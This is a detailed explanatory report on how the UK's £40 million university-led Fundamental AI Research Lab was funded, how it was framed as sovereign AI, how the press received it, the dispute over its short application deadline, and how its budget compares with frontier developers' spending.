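# How the UK's £40 million state-backed AI research lab was received as a bet on sovereign AI

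## What the government offered in March 2026

The Fundamental AI Research Lab is a university-led centre for basic research in AI. In March 2026 the UK government offered to fund it with up to £40 million over six years, plus free time on the country's public supercomputers, and invited universities to compete for it. Ministers talked mostly about scientific breakthroughs, but much of the press saw the lab as a move towards sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build, run or secure access to AI without depending on the decisions of foreign companies or governments. By June the plan had grown to two labs and £60 million. Critics and supporters have argued since then over whether the sum is large enough to matter, and whether research that isn't aimed at a product can make a country less dependent on foreign AI.

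### The institutions and the policy

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AI policy, announced the lab. In March 2026 its Secretary of State was Liz Kendall and its AI minister was Kanishka Narayan. DSIT left the competition to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, which had a budget of £9.2 billion for 2026–27, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven research councils, wrote the call for bids and ran the selection.

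The computing time was to come from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In a one-year update to the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, ministers described AIRR as free public computing for researchers, businesses and start-ups.

DSIT commissioned Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, to write the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025). He argued that Britain should be an "AI maker, not an AI taker", and wanted the AIRR to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. His fiftieth and last recommendation was to create a unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise the country's stake in frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) by investing in companies, forming joint ventures and making concentrated bets on strategically important research areas.

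DSIT created the Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. The unit gave early funding to research projects, with £8 million for a drug-discovery dataset and £5 million for a fellowship scheme, but it soon came to resemble a venture capital fund. Kendall formally launched it on 16 April 2026 and stressed in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026) that an independent investment committee would choose the companies, free from political interference. The UK Sovereign AI Fund advertises equity investments of up to £10 million in start-ups. The research lab is a separate scheme. EPSRC barred bidders based solely in industry, and the winner would receive grants rather than equity investment.

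The lab follows more directly from UKRI's first AI strategy, published on 19 February 2026, less than a fortnight before the lab was announced. UKRI promised to spend more than £1.6 billion on AI in six areas, the first of which is the mathematics, computer science and engineering behind new AI systems. National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy* reported that the sum covers four years and includes work that UKRI carries out on DSIT's behalf. The lab fits that description, so its £40 million is probably part of the £1.6 billion. Spread evenly over six years, the lab's funding comes to about £6.7 million a year, compared with an average of £400 million a year for the whole strategy.

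### What British politicians mean by sovereign AI

The government had no settled definition of AI sovereignty when it announced the lab. An MP asked on 18 March whether DSIT was working on one. Five days later, Narayan (2026) replied in *Government Departments* that countries use the term differently and that officials were still working through the issues.

MPs had already debated the problem for an hour in the Commons on 10 March (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, complained that the Action Plan refers repeatedly to sovereign AI and sovereign compute (computing power) but defines neither. She was right about sovereign AI, but Clifford did define sovereign compute, as machines that the public sector owns or allocates so that the state can quickly use them for national priorities. He expected them to be the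 smallest part of the country's supply, after privately owned data centres in Britain and capacity shared with allies.

The weakest definition of sovereignty is the ability to choose. The Bennett School's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a Cambridge policy brief, calls for an agenda that preserves the UK's ability to make strategic choices about how AI develops and how people use it. Onwurah thought this type of definition was too easy to satisfy. She pointed out that under a parliamentary briefing's definition, which was based on making informed choices, picking between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would count as sovereignty.

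Ministers ask for somewhat more. Replying to the debate, Narayan (2026), in *Technology Sovereignty*, defined sovereignty as "strategic leverage" over a technology, enough to guarantee continued access to whatever the country critically needs. He said a country first gets enough of the inputs, such as chips, then buys them from several suppliers so that it can bargain, and finally builds its own in the areas that matter most. Kendall (2026) took the same line in April in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech to a defence think tank. She contrasted countries that want to own everything from energy and chips to models and applications with Britain, which wanted to reduce its over-dependence and become a partner that others cannot do without. Julia Lopez, the Conservative spokeswoman in the March debate, took a similar position, speaking of resilience and influence and ruling out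 self-reliance as unrealistic.

The stronger sense of sovereignty concerns what happens when a supplier refuses access. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat on Onwurah's committee, suggested that sovereign technology is technology a foreign power could not switch off. Turobov (2025) similarly argues in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* that a truly sovereign path requires building capacity at home. It was unclear how far ministers would go in that direction. When Onwurah asked Narayan whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, needs to be British, he said there was no binary answer. He added that Britain might need to develop some of its own capability in small models, or in distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

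A basic research lab does very little for sovereignty in Wrigley's sense, at least for years. If an American company withdrew its model tomorrow, hospitals and ministries could not use a research programme as a replacement. The lab has a better claim to sovereignty in the sense of leverage. Onwurah outlined the argument, without endorsing it, that foreign companies may hesitate to cut off a country that leads in some science they need. Whether or not that is true, people who called the lab "sovereign AI" and people who denied it were often using different definitions.

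The government did not call the lab "sovereign" in March, and the word does not appear in its press release of 4 March, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. Narayan came closest to the idea there when he said that a country breaking new ground in AI could build its values in from the start. By July ministers put the total for sovereign AI at £1.6 billion, according to a parliamentary answer quoted by the House of Lords Library. That total included the £500 million fund and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, but not the lab. UKRI's total is the same size but refers to different money. However, EPSRC's first stated aim for the lab was to secure "the UK's stake in the next generation of AI systems", which is close to the mandate that Clifford had written for the Sovereign AI Unit.

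### How the £40 million adds up

EPSRC set out the terms in UKRI's funding call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*. The winner would receive two grants at the start and could apply for a third, much larger one about six months later, so the offer was never a single grant of £40 million.

The full economic cost of a research project is its whole cost, including overheads such as buildings and administration as well as salaries and travel. EPSRC normally pays 80% of this and the university pays the rest, but in this case EPSRC offered to pay for doctoral training grants in full.

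| Grant | Full cost | EPSRC pays | University pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First research grant, 18 months | £7.5m | £6.0m | £1.5m |
| Training grant, six years, at least ten doctoral students | £1.9m | £1.9m | nil |
| Second research grant, five years, only after a review | £40.0m | £32.0m | £8.0m |
| Total | £49.4m | £39.9m | £9.5m |

The middle column shows the government's £40 million. EPSRC staff gave the same split in rounder numbers in UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form*, an internal check on whether the competition would disadvantage anyone. They listed £38 million for research, funded at 80% of full cost, and £2 million for training, funded at 100%.

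The figures are easy to misread because the call uses £40 million for both the total that EPSRC would pay and the full cost of the second research grant, of which EPSRC would pay £32 million. The patent firm Marks & Clerk told clients that a successful applicant could receive a maximum of £9.4 million, but that is the full cost of the first two grants combined, of which EPSRC would pay £7.9 million.

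The winner could count on only £7.9 million, because the other £32 million, four fifths of the headline figure, depended on the review. The lab would receive about £4 million a year from EPSRC for research in its first 18 months, rising to £6.4 million a year if it passed.

Universities would have to find £9.5 million, a fifth of the total, for research with a full cost of £47.5 million. EPSRC asked for no other contribution from the host at this first stage, and told its reviewers to ignore any extra money a university might offer. But universities would still face other costs, such as supervisors' time, which could not be charged to the grant. A Lords committee had warned in November 2025 that Britain's university research base was under financial threat, so £9.5 million was not a trivial request. The required contribution also favoured large, well-off institutions, though the demand for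 a world-leading record in AI would have done that anyway.

The training money looks ample by comparison. Ten students, each with the minimum stipend of £21,805 and fees of £5,238 a year, would cost about £1.1 million over four years at 2026–27 rates. EPSRC allowed up to £350,000 for managing the programme. That leaves more than £400,000 for travel, equipment, inflation and better stipends, or for an extra student or two. Up to half of the students could come from abroad, compared with EPSRC's previous limit of 30%.

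### Computing time

On top of the cash, EPSRC offered the lab 2 million GPU hours a year on the AIRR, which would total 12 million over six years. A GPU hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit) running for one hour, so 2 million a year equals about 230 chips running day and night. The allowance for the first 18 months was 3 million hours, the same rate.

The government valued this at tens of millions of pounds but gave no exact figure. At £20 million, the lowest value that fits that description, each hour would be worth about £1.70.

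EPSRC's call described the allowance as guaranteed in one place and as "up to" 2 million hours in another. It also made all use of the AIRR subject to the government's priorities. Ministers could delay the lab's work if they needed the machines for a national crisis or for other large-scale research of public benefit, though EPSRC promised advance notice and help with rescheduling. A delay could be a nuisance for a team in the middle of training a model, but it follows from Clifford's view that the state should be able to redirect public machines at short notice.

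The Sovereign AI fund offers each start-up it backs up to 1 million GPU hours, half the lab's annual allowance. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* confirms that these hours also come from the AIRR, so the lab would share it with the start-ups. Kendall said in April that several companies already had access and thirty more were in the pipeline.

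### What the winner had to do

EPSRC let bidders choose their research topic. It asked for one vision that could change the course of AI model development, in areas that commercial AI labs were not pursuing because the work was too early or too risky. The press release listed some flaws in current systems that such research might fix, including hallucinations, but bidders did not have to address them. They could not propose a bigger version of an existing model. The call states that the necessary advances "will not simply emerge from scaling models".

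The lab had to commit to making its data, code and methods as open as it could, and to getting its findings into use through open sourcing (publishing software for anyone to use and modify) and by helping industry adopt them. This is normal good practice for public research, but it fits poorly with the stronger idea of sovereignty, because a company in California can read an open paper as easily as one in Cambridge. EPSRC also hoped the lab would attract investment from frontier labs and multinationals. It wanted foreign companies as partners, which is compatible with leverage but less so with independence.

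Over its lifetime, the lab had to bring in "substantial match funding" from companies or other partners, in cash or in kind, and move towards funding itself by the end of the award. EPSRC set no target figure but suggested that partners could endow professorships, top up academic salaries or host researchers in their own buildings. Bidders could describe existing partnerships in the first application but could not formally add project partners until the review.

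Officials planned to stay closely involved in the lab. Its leaders would meet EPSRC and DSIT at least monthly until the review, give EPSRC a seat on the leadership board and report on progress every six months. An advisory board with members from industry, academia and DSIT would meet quarterly. The lab could not use the first research grant to buy any single item of equipment costing over £25,000, so it could not buy major hardware of its own and would have to rely on the AIRR.

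Only one bid would win. Each organisation could lead only one bid, and each researcher could appear on only one. Consortia were welcome but not compulsory. EPSRC first restricted applications to universities, then on 5 March opened them to other research organisations, provided each consortium included a body able to award degrees.

### The timetable and the stage gate

The call opened on 2 March 2026, two days before the press release. Applicants had to declare their intention to bid by 16 March and submit their bids by 4pm on 31 March. An expert panel would interview them on 16 and 17 April, and the lab would start work on 1 May. Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and one of DSIT's AI ambassadors, was to chair the panel.

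Applicants had four weeks to write the bid, and there were about two more from interview to opening day. EPSRC's staff knew the schedule was tight. They wrote in the equality assessment that DSIT and EPSRC were working "at pace" towards the May start, and that they had given a week's advance notice of the competition to a group of universities with which EPSRC has standing agreements. They also wrote that the dates might be difficult for parents, carers and people observing religious festivals. They formally concluded that they should proceed with caution, because the timescale did not allow them to remove these problems fully.

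The haste is also the main reason EPSRC split the award with a stage gate, a review that a project must pass before the funder releases the larger part of its money. A programme of this size would normally need a long application covering partners, management, ethics and spending. The stage gate let EPSRC ask first for a short one, with four pages on the vision and approach plus some supporting answers, and judge mainly whether the team had a strong idea and could lead a large programme. EPSRC could leave the harder questions about partnerships and responsible research until later.

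The lab would then have about six months to organise itself before submitting a full proposal, around November 2026, for the five-year grant of up to £32 million. A second expert panel would review the proposal, and EPSRC aimed to give its decision by the start of February 2027. The new grant would begin on 1 May 2027, overlapping with the last six months of the first grant.

EPSRC timed the decision to give staff on fixed-term contracts enough notice. The first grant would run to the end of October 2027, so an answer in February would give them well over the six months that EPSRC considered the minimum. Doctoral students were better protected because their grant covered the full six years whatever the panel decided. A lab that failed the review would lose its research money in autumn 2027 but still have at least ten doctoral students to support until they finished.

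By the time of the decision in November, the lab could have hired some people and perhaps started a few projects, but a high-risk programme in basic AI would be unlikely to have results after six months. The second panel would therefore have to judge the plan, the team and the partners the lab had signed up, on much the same kind of evidence as the first panel had in April.

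## First responses from the press, commentators and researchers

Journalists, not ministers, were the first to call the lab a bid for sovereign AI. Most of the March coverage repeated what officials said, but some reports said, without quoting anyone, that the government also wanted to rely less on American companies.

### Where the sovereignty framing came from

The word "sovereign" does not appear in the UK government's press release, UKRI's much longer funding call or the equality assessment that accompanies the call. EPSRC did use the word "independent" in the call, but to describe the lab's research agenda and its advisory board. Narayan wanted the next big breakthroughs to be "made in Britain", and Kedar Pandya, an executive director at EPSRC, said the lab would help the UK remain at the forefront of AI. A country could achieve both and still rely on Californian companies for the AI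 it uses every day.

Press coverage linked the lab to sovereign AI on the first day. Tech.eu's *UK government commits £40M to discover AI “breakthroughs” in new AI lab* said, in the reporter's own words, that the government was looking to "rev up its sovereign AI credentials". The article also mentioned the Sovereign AI Unit and its chair, James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton, but did not explain that the unit and the lab were separate schemes.

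The trade publication Capacity ran a more combative headline, *UK launches £40m ‘Moonshot’ AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026). Most of the article came from the press release, which did not mention a moonshot, the United States or China.

The Pakistani broadcaster BOL News went furthest, reporting in *UK unveils £40M frontier AI lab to strengthen tech independence* that the government had announced plans to build "sovereign AI" so that it could rely less on Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. BOL named no source for this. It also reported remarks by Narayan that are not in the press release, including that Britain suits leading researchers because they can work there without heavy influence from the government or large corporations. He may well have made these remarks in an interview with another outlet. But researchers' freedom from corporate influence is different from a country's freedom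 from foreign suppliers, and BOL did not quote Narayan on the latter.

Some of the later pages credit the Financial Times, where Madhumita Murgia reported on the lab. The news aggregator Ground News listed her article with a summary saying that the lab was modelled on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk science that was itself inspired by DARPA, the American military's research agency. BOL also compared the lab to ARIA. The press release does not make this comparison, so BOL may have drawn on the Financial Times, directly or at second hand. The newspaper's summary and subheading mention breakthroughs in science, healthcare and transport but not sovereignty or independence, so a credit to the Financial Times is poor evidence that the sovereignty framing began there.

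Less careful sites stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it. Park (2026), in *UK Government Launches £40 Million AI Research Lab to Challenge US Dominance*, credited the Financial Times and presented "tech independence", in quotation marks, as the government's position. The page, written for finance executives, carried two different bylines and the label "Needs Review". It described the lab's governance as undisclosed, although EPSRC had published the rules two days earlier. BTW Media, citing The News, reported that the government had called the lab a "moonshot" to strengthen technological independence. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK Plans £40M State-Backed AI Research Lab to Challenge U.S. and China* called the sovereign AI frame "explicit" and listed the official press release as its source.

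Describing the lab as a bet on sovereign AI was wrong as an account of what ministers said in March, but reasonable as an interpretation of what they were doing. The government already had a £500 million fund for sovereign AI, and MPs debated technological sovereignty six days after the announcement. Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out that China also published a five-year plan that week with technological independence among its goals. A reader who had been following any of this could easily take EPSRC's stated aim of securing the UK's stake in the next generation of AI to imply ownership.

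The government then made the two schemes harder to tell apart. On 16 April, the day EPSRC had set for the first interviews with bidders, Kendall launched the investment fund under the name Sovereign AI and promised "greater control" over the technology. In June officials used similar language about the research labs. UKRI's announcement included the phrase "sovereign capability", and Narayan spoke of "reducing reliance on others" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026).

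### Reactions from outside government

Independent comment in March was sparse. Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* (2026) stayed close to the press release and did not mention sovereignty. So did Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*, though it added background on UKRI's strategy, including its aim for Britain to lead in fields such as explainable AI and sustainable models by 2031. UKTN's *UK government to launch new £40m AI research lab* (2026) also relied on official material, and Greenberg's *UK Launches new AI Research Lab Backed with £40M* repeated parts of the announcement almost word for word.

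Government Transformation's *DSIT and UKRI launch AI research lab* mistakenly identified Peter Kyle as technology secretary and quoted him on Britain's proud history of scientific discovery. Kendall held that post at the time, and the press release contains no such quotation from anyone.

Narayan, Hadsell and Pandya supplied nearly all the quotations in the trade press, and all three had a role in the scheme. Narayan's department was paying for it, Hadsell was to chair the selection panel and Pandya's organisation was running the competition. Hadsell praised Britain's "world-class talent and academic ecosystem", and Pandya argued that university research underpins today's AI systems and would power the next generation. They made a general case for public research but did not discuss whether a university lab could make Britain less dependent on the companies that sell AI.

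The trade reports quoted no think tank, industry body or university researcher from outside the scheme. The patent firm Marks & Clerk offered a brief outside view in *UK Government Announces New AI Research Lab As Part Of £1.6bn Strategy* (Gregory, 2026). Gregory expected people to welcome the lab as a first step, but thought those who cared about UK AI would want the full delivery plan and details of where the rest of UKRI's money was going. He was commenting more on the £1.6 billion strategy than on the lab.

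Capacity argued that Britain has plenty of talent and good universities, but has fallen behind because its companies have less access to capital, struggle to grow and have little sovereign computing power to draw on. It said ministers hoped that investing in basic research and national computing would stop other countries from commercialising British discoveries first.

If Capacity's diagnosis is right, the lab addresses only part of the problem. Free time on public supercomputers would help with computing power. But the grants would mostly fund more of what Britain already does well, and they include no capital for companies to turn discoveries into products. That is left to the Sovereign AI fund and private investors. For the lab to serve independence as Capacity described it, British companies would have to take up its discoveries before foreign ones did, but EPSRC wanted the lab to publish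 as openly as it could.

BTW Media was more hopeful about the money. It called £40 million modest beside American and Chinese spending, but argued that public funding for frontier research often attracts private investment because investors see it as a sign of long-term commitment. It gave no example from AI. Park raised two practical questions that more reputable outlets missed: whether the lab could recruit researchers when private labs pay much more, and whether regulated industries might one day have to buy British models. Recruitment was a real difficulty, which EPSRC had anticipated by suggesting that partners could top up academic salaries. The question about compulsory purchases was speculation, since nothing in the call concerned procurement.

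University researchers may have had good reasons to stay quiet. Much of Britain's senior AI faculty worked at institutions that were deciding whether to bid for the single award. Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam (2025), for example, had published ideas on sovereignty the previous November, including that the National Health Service could be an early customer for British AI companies. In March it was coordinating the university's application for the lab. Researchers also had little to assess yet, because EPSRC had left the research topic to the bidders and the lab had no director.

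### Google DeepMind and the selection panel

Hadsell's appointment to lead the panel choosing the lab fits awkwardly with the idea that the lab was a bid for independence. She had worked at Google DeepMind since 2014, the year Google bought the London start-up, and by 2026 she led the company's frontier AI work. BOL listed Google first among the companies that Britain supposedly wanted to rely on less, but did not mention that a Google executive would lead the panel. The outlets that did report her role did not comment on it, and Tech.eu described her only as a researcher at Google DeepMind.

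There was a good case for choosing Hadsell. EPSRC wanted research that commercial labs were neglecting, and an outsider can only guess what those labs have tried, dropped or never considered. She would know much of this for at least one of them. Her own research has included continual learning, which aims to let a system learn new things without losing what it already knows. Unreliable memory was one of the faults the UK government hoped the research might fix. A British professor of similar standing would quite likely have worked at a university that was bidding, which would have been a more direct conflict of interest.

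The case against her is that the position gave a senior employee of a possible competitor an early look at the best unpublished ideas in British AI. Google also recruits from the same small group of people. Even a scrupulous chair might prefer proposals that made sense to someone at a large company, or underrate an approach because her colleagues had given up on it.

UKRI's rules limited these risks somewhat. Applicants could tell EPSRC in confidence about conflicts of interest that should affect its choice of panel members. The panel could only recommend a winner. EPSRC made the final decision, mainly on quality, and reserved the right to consider the "strategic context". None of the March reports accused Hadsell of favouring her employer. Her role gave Google some influence over who received the money in a single round of the competition, but no control over what the lab did afterwards.

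### Investment from frontier labs

The call's aim of attracting investment from frontier labs could have a longer-lasting effect. Besides match funding, EPSRC expected companies to second staff to the lab and host its researchers on secondment. It also wanted partners to keep the lab aware of "commercial needs and priorities". That could conflict with EPSRC's instruction to study what commercial labs were not working on. A company that pays part of a professor's salary will usually hope for research it can use, although it might pay just to maintain contact with good researchers.

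Supporters of this approach can point out that the public money would run out after six years and that frontier labs have money, engineers and experience of training large models. ai@cam had argued that government could structure partnerships with major technology companies to build British capacity as well as provide access to frontier models. That would depend heavily on the terms, since a partnership would add much more to British capacity by training researchers and leaving them with working methods than by giving them free access to a company's model.

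In February, OpenAI and Microsoft had already pledged money to the Alignment Project, an international research programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute to keep advanced AI safe and under human control. Capacity noted that the pledges came amid questions about digital sovereignty. OpenAI also said that London would become its largest hub outside the United States, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, praised the city's concentration of expertise. The government could reasonably count both as successes because they brought money and jobs to Britain, but the hub's researchers work for an American company, which decides what to do with their results.

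The government's wider policy that spring showed the same tension. Shehadi (2026), in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, reported at the end of April that ministers were still pushing to "reduce over-dependency" by encouraging domestic companies to grow, even as American companies expanded rapidly in the capital. Narayan said in Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future not rely on others says Kanishka Narayan* that the £500 million fund did not aim for complete technological independence. He did want a "sovereign level" of data centre capacity, so that Britain would not have to rely entirely on foreign-owned facilities.

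Foreign investment in the lab could add to Britain's leverage if the companies came to need its research and would lose something by withdrawing. But the lab would itself become dependent if it relied on frontier labs to pay its salaries.

EPSRC included some protection by requiring the lab to check international collaborators and to deal with regulators if concerns arose under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block or attach conditions to deals involving sensitive technologies. Those rules could stop an unfriendly buyer from acquiring a company that grew out of the lab, but they would not keep researchers from taking better-paid jobs at large companies, which is the more common way universities lose their work to those companies.

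### The dispute over the deadline

The most detailed criticism of the competition was about its timetable, not sovereignty. The dates in UKRI's notice gave applicants 22 working days, whereas UKRI's standard is at least eight weeks, or about 40 working days.

Researchers inside a large university had less time than that, because each institution could lead only one bid and had to decide internally who would write it. In *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call*, Cambridge's data science centre, C2D3, asked interested colleagues to email the coordinating team by 5pm on 11 March with a brief note of their area of focus. Anyone who first heard of the lab from the government's announcement had a week to respond. Cambridge then had 20 days to settle on a single vision, assemble a team and submit.

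EPSRC had simplified the application, but it still took substantial work. Besides the four pages on vision and approach, UKRI's form had sections with a combined limit of about 7,500 words, on topics such as the team's record, student training and use of resources. Applicants also had to cost the doctoral places and obtain a statement of support approved by the vice-chancellor or someone of similar rank. EPSRC promised to confirm interview times by Monday 13 April for interviews that Thursday and Friday, and expected a senior university leader to attend.

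EPSRC also changed the rules while people were applying. On the fourth day, it widened eligibility beyond universities. On 13 March, one working day before institutions had to declare their intention to bid, it clarified that the list of partners they gave at that stage was not binding.

Tech Jacks Solutions reported in March that researchers were criticising the lab's short application window. The fullest public complaint came on 8 June, in Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s three-day research grant call ‘unfair on applicants’* (2026). Kirsty Grainger, a former head of strategy at UKRI who now runs research services at the University of Bath, objected mainly to a £10 million competition for offshore wind technology. Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, opened it on 29 May and closed it on 3 June, leaving three working days to apply. Applicants had received a general warning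 in mid-April, but the full details came out only the day before it opened. Grainger cited the AI lab as an earlier case of the same problem, along with a £30 million energy research call open for less than a month.

She objected that short deadlines put heavy demands on already strained university research offices and kept out some of the best ideas and teams. She called this a matter of quality as well as of equality and diversity. These are connected because a competition that only well-staffed institutions and unusually available people can enter receives fewer good bids.

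Grainger said the staff who ran the calls were responding rationally to the system they worked in. According to her, UKRI learns its total budget from a government spending review, but the research councils may not learn their shares until later. They hesitate to start new programmes in case they get less than they expect. They then have to fit most of the first year's new spending into a few months, because they cannot carry money over from one financial year to the next.

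A UKRI spokesperson told Times Higher Education that its standard application window was still eight weeks, to support strong proposals and fairness. The spokesperson said "external or strategic factors" sometimes made a shorter window necessary, and that UKRI then expected its teams to compensate, for example by announcing a call early or asking for less in the application.

EPSRC left many of the harder questions about the AI lab until the later review, but its early announcement was much less satisfactory. The only advance notice recorded in UKRI's equality assessment was a week's warning to universities with standing agreements. That gave them about five weeks while everyone else had four, so a measure meant to make the short deadline fairer also favoured institutions that were already close to the funder.

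The equality assessment is the best evidence in the dispute because EPSRC's own staff wrote it before the call opened. Lisa Coles, EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, signed it on 24 February. Staff recorded that pregnant applicants might be less available, in addition to the difficulties for parents, carers and religious observers. They did not name the religious festivals, but Eid al-Fitr, Passover and Easter fell between the opening of the call and the interviews. Their remedies were modest. They would publish the key dates as early as possible, ask applicants which times did not suit them and allow them to attend interviews remotely.

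The assessment form offered four possible conclusions, including changing the activity to remove the harm and stopping it. EPSRC chose to proceed with caution, an option for cases where officials know that an activity "may favour some people less than others" and see no proportionate alternative. EPSRC added the assessment to the call's web page on 16 March, the last day for institutions to declare their intention to bid.

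Staff wrote that they had kept the call open for as long as the start date of 1 May allowed. The only explanation in the assessment for why that date mattered is a reference to "required strategic timescales".

Grainger's account of the budget rules partly explains the timing. The lab was due to start a month into the 2026–27 financial year, so EPSRC was not trying to spend leftover money before the end of March, but an early start would let it spend more of its 2026–27 allocation before the next deadline. Her point about late budget decisions fits better. EPSRC staff had agreed the two-stage design in January but could not tell even their closest universities about the competition until DSIT confirmed the funding, apparently in the second half of February.

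EPSRC could have given applicants eight weeks. A call that opened on 2 March would have closed on 27 April, and with the same gaps for interviews and setting up, the lab could have started in late May. EPSRC saved about four weeks by giving applicants less time, but the government did not announce the winners until late June, more than seven weeks after the planned start.

The result does not show whether the haste lowered the quality of the bids. Officials eventually backed two labs instead of the planned one, so they evidently found at least two proposals worth funding, but nobody can judge the teams that never applied. EPSRC allowed more time for a smaller competition. UKERC's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists an EPSRC call for high-risk research on explainable AI that ran from 11 August to 20 October, giving applicants ten weeks to ask for at most £602,500 each.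 UKRI's chief executive had also promised researchers, in an update on UKRI's funding plans, that it would in future be "much clearer about the pipeline of opportunities coming". Earlier notice of this kind would have helped bidders for the lab more than anything EPSRC did once the call was open.

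## £40 million against the budgets of frontier developers

The lab's £40 million grant is worth $53 million over six years, or £6.7 million ($8.9 million) a year, at $1.33 to the pound, the rate used for every conversion here. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, now spend tens of billions of dollars. The gap looks larger or smaller depending on which of their figures a critic uses, and the most quoted figure is the least useful for the comparison.

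### Total spending

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported at the end of October, in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's xAI) together planned up to $828 billion of capital investment in 2026. That is about 93,000 times the lab's yearly grant. Alphabet alone planned to spend up to $205 billion, equivalent to the lab's yearly grant every 23 minutes.

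Anthropic's costs are unusually well documented because it filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in October. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic incurs $8.9 million in expenses in a little over an hour. Some of these expenses were unrelated to AI research. The company cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations.

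OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts cited in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). At that rate, it would have spent the lab's whole six-year grant in about 14 hours. Its costs have risen since. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the company on track to use $45 billion more cash than it takes in, so its total spending must be even higher. OpenAI's president has testified that it would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and finances.

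The gap is also growing quickly, because the lab's grant is a fixed cash sum while frontier developers are spending more each year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in February its long-run computing bill would be around $600 billion, then raised the figure to $856 billion in July.

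### Spending on research

Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and much of that capacity goes to serving customers. Google uses some of its chips for advertising systems and rents others to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Alphabet's $205 billion therefore also covers advertising and chip rental, which limits its value as a comparison for a British grant to a university lab.

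The same measure can also make a frontier developer look small. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was $482 million, a figure that surprised Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. It was low because Anthropic mostly rents its chips, and rent counts as an operating expense. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

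A better comparison would use only what companies spend on research. OpenAI's 2025 accounts included roughly $19 billion for research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. That total covers staff as well as chips. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research computing alone at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running them for customers.

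The split between research and serving customers is harder to estimate for 2026. Forlini (2026) noted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that computing was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter, at $5.6 billion. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third. At that rate, Anthropic would be spending around $24 billion a year on research computing if research still took 60% of the total, as in 2025. But its customers now use far more of its capacity, so a third to a half is probably a safer guess, or $13 billion to $20 billion.

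Google does not report how much Google DeepMind, its AI lab, spends on research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the lab's computing power at the equivalent of roughly 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts commonly use for comparison. Renting that many at $2 an hour would cost $18 billion to $44 billion a year. Google must pay less than that because it designs many of its own chips, and the total includes computing used to run its models for users.

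| Spending | Yearly amount | Multiple of the lab's yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by five technology companies, 2026 plans | up to $828bn | 93,000 |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, 2026 plan | up to $205bn | 23,000 |
| All Anthropic's operating expenses, at the rate of July to September 2026 | $70bn | 7,900 |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 plan | about $50bn | 5,600 |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | about $19bn | 2,100 |
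| OpenAI's research computing, 2025 projection | about $9bn | 1,000 |
| Anthropic's research computing, 2025 | about $4.1bn | 460 |

The table slightly understates the lab's resources because it leaves out the free computing time. At $2 an hour, 2 million GPU hours are worth $4 million a year, which would bring the lab's total resources to about $13 million. OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development is about 1,500 times that. Comparing only computing, however, widens the gap in the last two rows. Anthropic spent about 1,000 times the lab's $4 million on computing, and OpenAI spent more than 2,000 times that amount.

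The gap is tens of thousands to one in capital spending, but between 1,000 and 2,000 to one in research spending. The research gap is much smaller, but still too large for the lab to compete with these companies at their own work.

### What 2 million GPU hours can do

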